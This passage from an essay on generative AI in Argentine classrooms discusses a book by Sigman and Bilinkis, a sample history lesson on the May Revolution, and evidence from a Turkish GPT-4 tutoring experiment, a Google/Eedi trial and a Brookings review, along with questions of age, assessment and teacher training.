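A ban would be simpler, but it would protect pupils only while someone was watching. According to UNICEF, 95% of Argentine children aged 9 to 17 have their own mobile phone, so most pupils who can't use a chatbot in class could use one at home. A ban would also rule out the uses of AI that Sigman and Bilinkis recommend. Letting pupils use AI however they like would leave each of them to decide how much effort to make, and a tired fourteen-year-old with three pieces of homework is unlikely to judge that well.

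Choosing is harder for teachers than following either of these policies, because a task can be fine to delegate in one lesson and not in another. A pupil in a geography lesson can let a program draw a graph of rainfall and spend the time working out why it rains more in the west. In a maths lesson on graphs, he needs to draw the graph himself, because that is what he is there to learn.

Daniel Susskind, an Oxford specialist in technology and work, recommends much the same combination. He told Marin (2026), in *La advertencia de un experto de Oxford*, that schools should teach pupils to use AI while strengthening reading, mathematics and critical thinking from the first years. He also warned that pupils who aren't taught with AI will fall behind, but this claim is more doubtful. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, objects in *Una nueva dirección para las y los estudiantes*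 (2026) that people have said the same about one classroom technology after another, and that school systems which invested heavily in technology did not necessarily get better results.

### Three uses of AI in one history lesson

Miranda Baires lists three ways the book recommends that schools use AI. It can produce material from a particular character's point of view, connect what pupils have to learn with what already interests them, and restore the value of asking good questions.

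Suppose a class in Buenos Aires is studying May 1810. After news arrived that French troops had overrun most of Spain, leading residents met on 22 May to decide whether the viceroy, who governed for the Spanish king, still had any authority. They voted to remove him, and three days later a local junta took power.

The teacher first asks a chatbot for a page in the voice of a Spanish merchant in the city. The merchant resents the viceroy for letting British ships trade there in 1809, but he fears that a local government would open the port permanently. The page shows pupils that people at the time had reasons to vote either way, which textbooks often leave out. The chatbot will also invent things, such as a cargo the merchant lost at sea. The pupils therefore read an extract from the minutes of the meeting, without AI, and mark which of the merchant's statements the minutes support, which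 they contradict and which they leave unsettled. If the chatbot did the marking too, the pupils would get very little practice.

For the second use, a girl who loves clothes gets the same quarrel explained through the price of cloth, which British merchants could sell for less than Spanish merchants could. A boy who likes ships gets it explained through the port. Each then has to explain in their own words how trade affected the vote, and name something that trade doesn't explain, such as why the meeting took place that week. Without that last step, the girl may think the revolution was only about cloth.

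A lesson built around each pupil's hobbies is close to the fun, made-to-measure product that Sigman and Bilinkis complain about on page 105. It can still be consistent with their complaint if the hobby only gets the pupil started and the minutes stay as hard to read as they were. Pastorino would probably still be uneasy. He asks whether pupils who depend on outside motivation will need a team of entertainers around the clock, and he would rather teach them to keep going after the interest wears off.

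For the third use, pupils write their own questions before they use a chatbot. Asking it "Why did the May Revolution happen?" will get them a paragraph they could have found in the textbook. A better question is why people call it a revolution when the new junta swore loyalty to the Spanish king. But a pupil can ask that only if he already knows about the oath and has noticed that it doesn't fit the idea of a revolution. Good questions depend on knowledge, so a school that wants more of them still has to teach some facts.

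Gatti (2024), in *Alfabetización e inteligencia artificial*, reports a paradox from the book: a tool that seems able to replace thought works like a mirror, because people have to think harder to tell it what they want. This was truer in 2023 than it is now. Current models can usually infer what a vague question means and answer it well, so pupils have less reason to ask a better one. Teachers have to give them that reason, for instance by marking their questions.

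Gatti, who teaches in Buenos Aires, suggests that when ChatGPT could do an assignment, pupils can compare their own text with the chatbot's, discuss what they took from its answer, look back at how they questioned it, or use its answer in a larger project. Comparing texts would be a good way to finish the history lesson. Each pupil would write a paragraph in class, without help, on whether the viceroy should have gone, and only then read the chatbot's version and decide whether it contains a point worth adding.

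### What Sigman said about cheating

When Martínez Ron met Sigman in Madrid in October 2023, he asked whether undetectable AI in art and homework was leading to a world of impostors. Sigman replied that this was nothing new, since fake news has been around for a long time and people have mixed reality with fiction since the *Iliad*. He then turned to his advice about Socratic conversation.

His reply deals with deception, which leads a teacher to misjudge one essay. The larger problem is that the pupil misses an afternoon's practice at writing, and he would miss it even if he told her he had used a chatbot.

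The mention of Socrates is more helpful. Gatti recounts that Socrates objected to writing because a text can't answer a reader's questions. A chatbot can, but it gives pupils the answer unless someone has instructed it otherwise. Socrates mostly asked the questions himself and left his pupils to find the answers. This difference greatly affects how much pupils learn.

### Experiments with pupils

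Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested it in a Turkish secondary school and published the results in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they sat an exam with no books or computers.

The classes differed only in the practice period. Some students had just their notes and textbook. Others also had a plain chatbot, much like ChatGPT, built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had a tutoring version of the same model. Its instructions included the correct solution to each problem, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

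During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, compared with pupils who had practised without AI, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower and the tutor group did about as well.

Many pupils had asked the plain chatbot for the answer. This hurt their learning, but they didn't report having learned less than the others, so a school can't rely on pupils to notice when they are using AI badly. GPT-4 got only about half of the problems right. Today's models would make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would improve the practice scores but also remove one of the few reasons a pupil had to check the working.

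This is the best evidence for protecting basic abilities, and it measures learning, which the studies of adults mostly left out. The exam came straight after the practice, though, so a lower score means that pupils learned less in that session, not that they lost anything they already knew. The ten years of data from tutoring software show a similar pattern over a longer period, but without random assignment.

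The tutor prevented the harm and more than doubled pupils' practice scores, but those pupils did no better in the exam than pupils who had used a textbook. On this evidence, guided use is safe, but a school would need some other reason to pay for it.

At the end of 2025, Google and Eedi, a company that runs an online maths platform, reported on a smaller British trial with 165 pupils in five secondary schools. Some pupils got written help from human tutors. Others got messages that a Google model had drafted and a human tutor had checked. The tutors sent about three quarters of these drafts with almost no changes. On the next topic, pupils who had the model's help solved 66% of new problems, against 61% for those with human tutors alone. The difference is modest and Google has an interest in the result, but the pupils solved these problems by themselves.

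Both experiments were in maths, where a hint is easy to tell apart from an answer. In the history lesson, a hint about how to arrange an argument may already be most of the argument. Neither experiment tested the merchant's monologue or the lesson about cloth, so the book's own three uses are plausible ideas that fit the evidence on guided use but weren't part of it.

A wider study by Brookings was gloomier, concluding that the risks of AI in education currently outweigh the benefits but that the damage can be repaired. Its researchers spent a year on a "premortem", an attempt to work out how a project could fail before it does. They consulted 505 pupils, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries, as well as a panel of experts, and reviewed more than 400 studies.

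Brookings argues that the risks and benefits are of different kinds, and that the risks count for more because they affect what children need in order to learn anything at all. AI may give a class better worksheets, but these won't do much good if pupils and teachers stop trusting each other because teachers suspect every good essay and pupils resent it. This is a sensible way to weigh them, but it is a judgment that does not follow from the 400 studies alone. Brookings says that rigorous long-term research is scarce, and calls its findings a first look at where education is heading. Mary Burns, who worked on the study, was a little more cautious in ProFuturo's *AI in Education*, where she said that the risks "may" outweigh the benefits.

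Two of Brookings' twelve recommendations are close to the book's position. It recommends that schools change what happens in lessons, and that they choose AI tools that teach pupils instead of telling them what to do. The Turkish experiment supports the second recommendation quite directly.

### Platforms and mental health

In the book's discussion of psychology (p. 152), Sigman and Bilinkis point to the rapid rise in anxiety disorders, panic attacks, eating disorders and depression, especially among the young, and say that people have much to gain from AI but also something to lose. Their warning covers digital platforms broadly, not only chatbots. Miranda Baires connects it with algorithms that compete for attention, push trivial or harmful content, feed obsessions with looks and popularity, and give users a false sense of connection.

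Anxiety can rise while platforms spread without the platforms causing it. Brookings cites somewhat better evidence, a study of 2.5 million fifteen-year-olds in 82 countries. As 3G mobile coverage spread between 2000 and 2018, their scores in maths, reading and science fell, and their social relationships and sense of belonging at school worsened. The study supports the worry about phones, but its data ended four years before ChatGPT appeared.

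The worry could still extend to chatbots. Brookings notes that children increasingly talk to AI "friends", and it wants companies to stop designing products that keep young users hooked. A flattering chatbot serves the same commercial purpose as an endless feed, which is to keep people using it. Adults might resist this more easily than children, and Argentine children get their first connected device at 9.6 years old on average, according to UNICEF.

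### Ages, exams and teachers

The book doesn't say at what age pupils should begin using AI, and Argentina now has to decide. Schulkin's *Más allá de las pruebas PISA* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the city of Buenos Aires announced that AI would be a compulsory part of the primary and secondary curriculum from 2027. *IA* (2026), an opinion article in the Argentine newspaper Perfil, cites a study showing that several mental operations develop fully between the ages of 10 and 15. The article adds that the study doesn't show how much it harms children to be spared the effort of those operations. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) also argues that the timing should follow children's development, and that AI makes basic skills more important.

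The book's principle is that a pupil should learn an ability before he delegates it, which suggests that there is no single right age for using AI. He might use it to check his spelling years before he uses it to outline an essay. The Turkish pupils were in secondary school and the plain chatbot still did them harm, so being a teenager is not enough. Children can learn *about* AI before they are ready to use it. A class of eight-year-olds can learn roughly how a language model works by playing at guessing the next word of a sentence.

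It is just as unclear how schools should assess pupils. For *Los chats de IA para hacer tareas escolares*, researchers in Argentina interviewed pupils in the first years of secondary school and their teachers. They hadn't planned to ask about AI, but the teachers were so concerned about it that it became a subject of the research. Supervised writing in class is the obvious remedy, but a forty-minute exam can't measure whether someone can work on one hard problem for three hours, the skill Sigman and Bilinkis most want schools to keep teaching.

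Gatti suggests giving more weight to speaking. A pupil who has to defend his essay aloud soon shows whether he understands it, and he can take as long as he likes to prepare. But with thirty pupils at ten minutes each, the teacher needs five hours for every essay she sets.

Teachers also need training. Burns calls them the most important factor in improving education, and Brookings recommends preparing them to teach with AI. IDB's *Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2026), which draws on Argentine experience, lists teacher training, clear teaching goals and adequate equipment among the conditions necessary for AI to improve learning. None of this settles whether ministries, universities or the companies that sell the software should do the training, and the companies have an obvious reason to offer it free. Training alone won't be enough. The Turkish tutor worked as well as it did because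 teachers had written down the mistakes their pupils were likely to make on each problem, and a school that wants the same will have to give its teachers time to do that.
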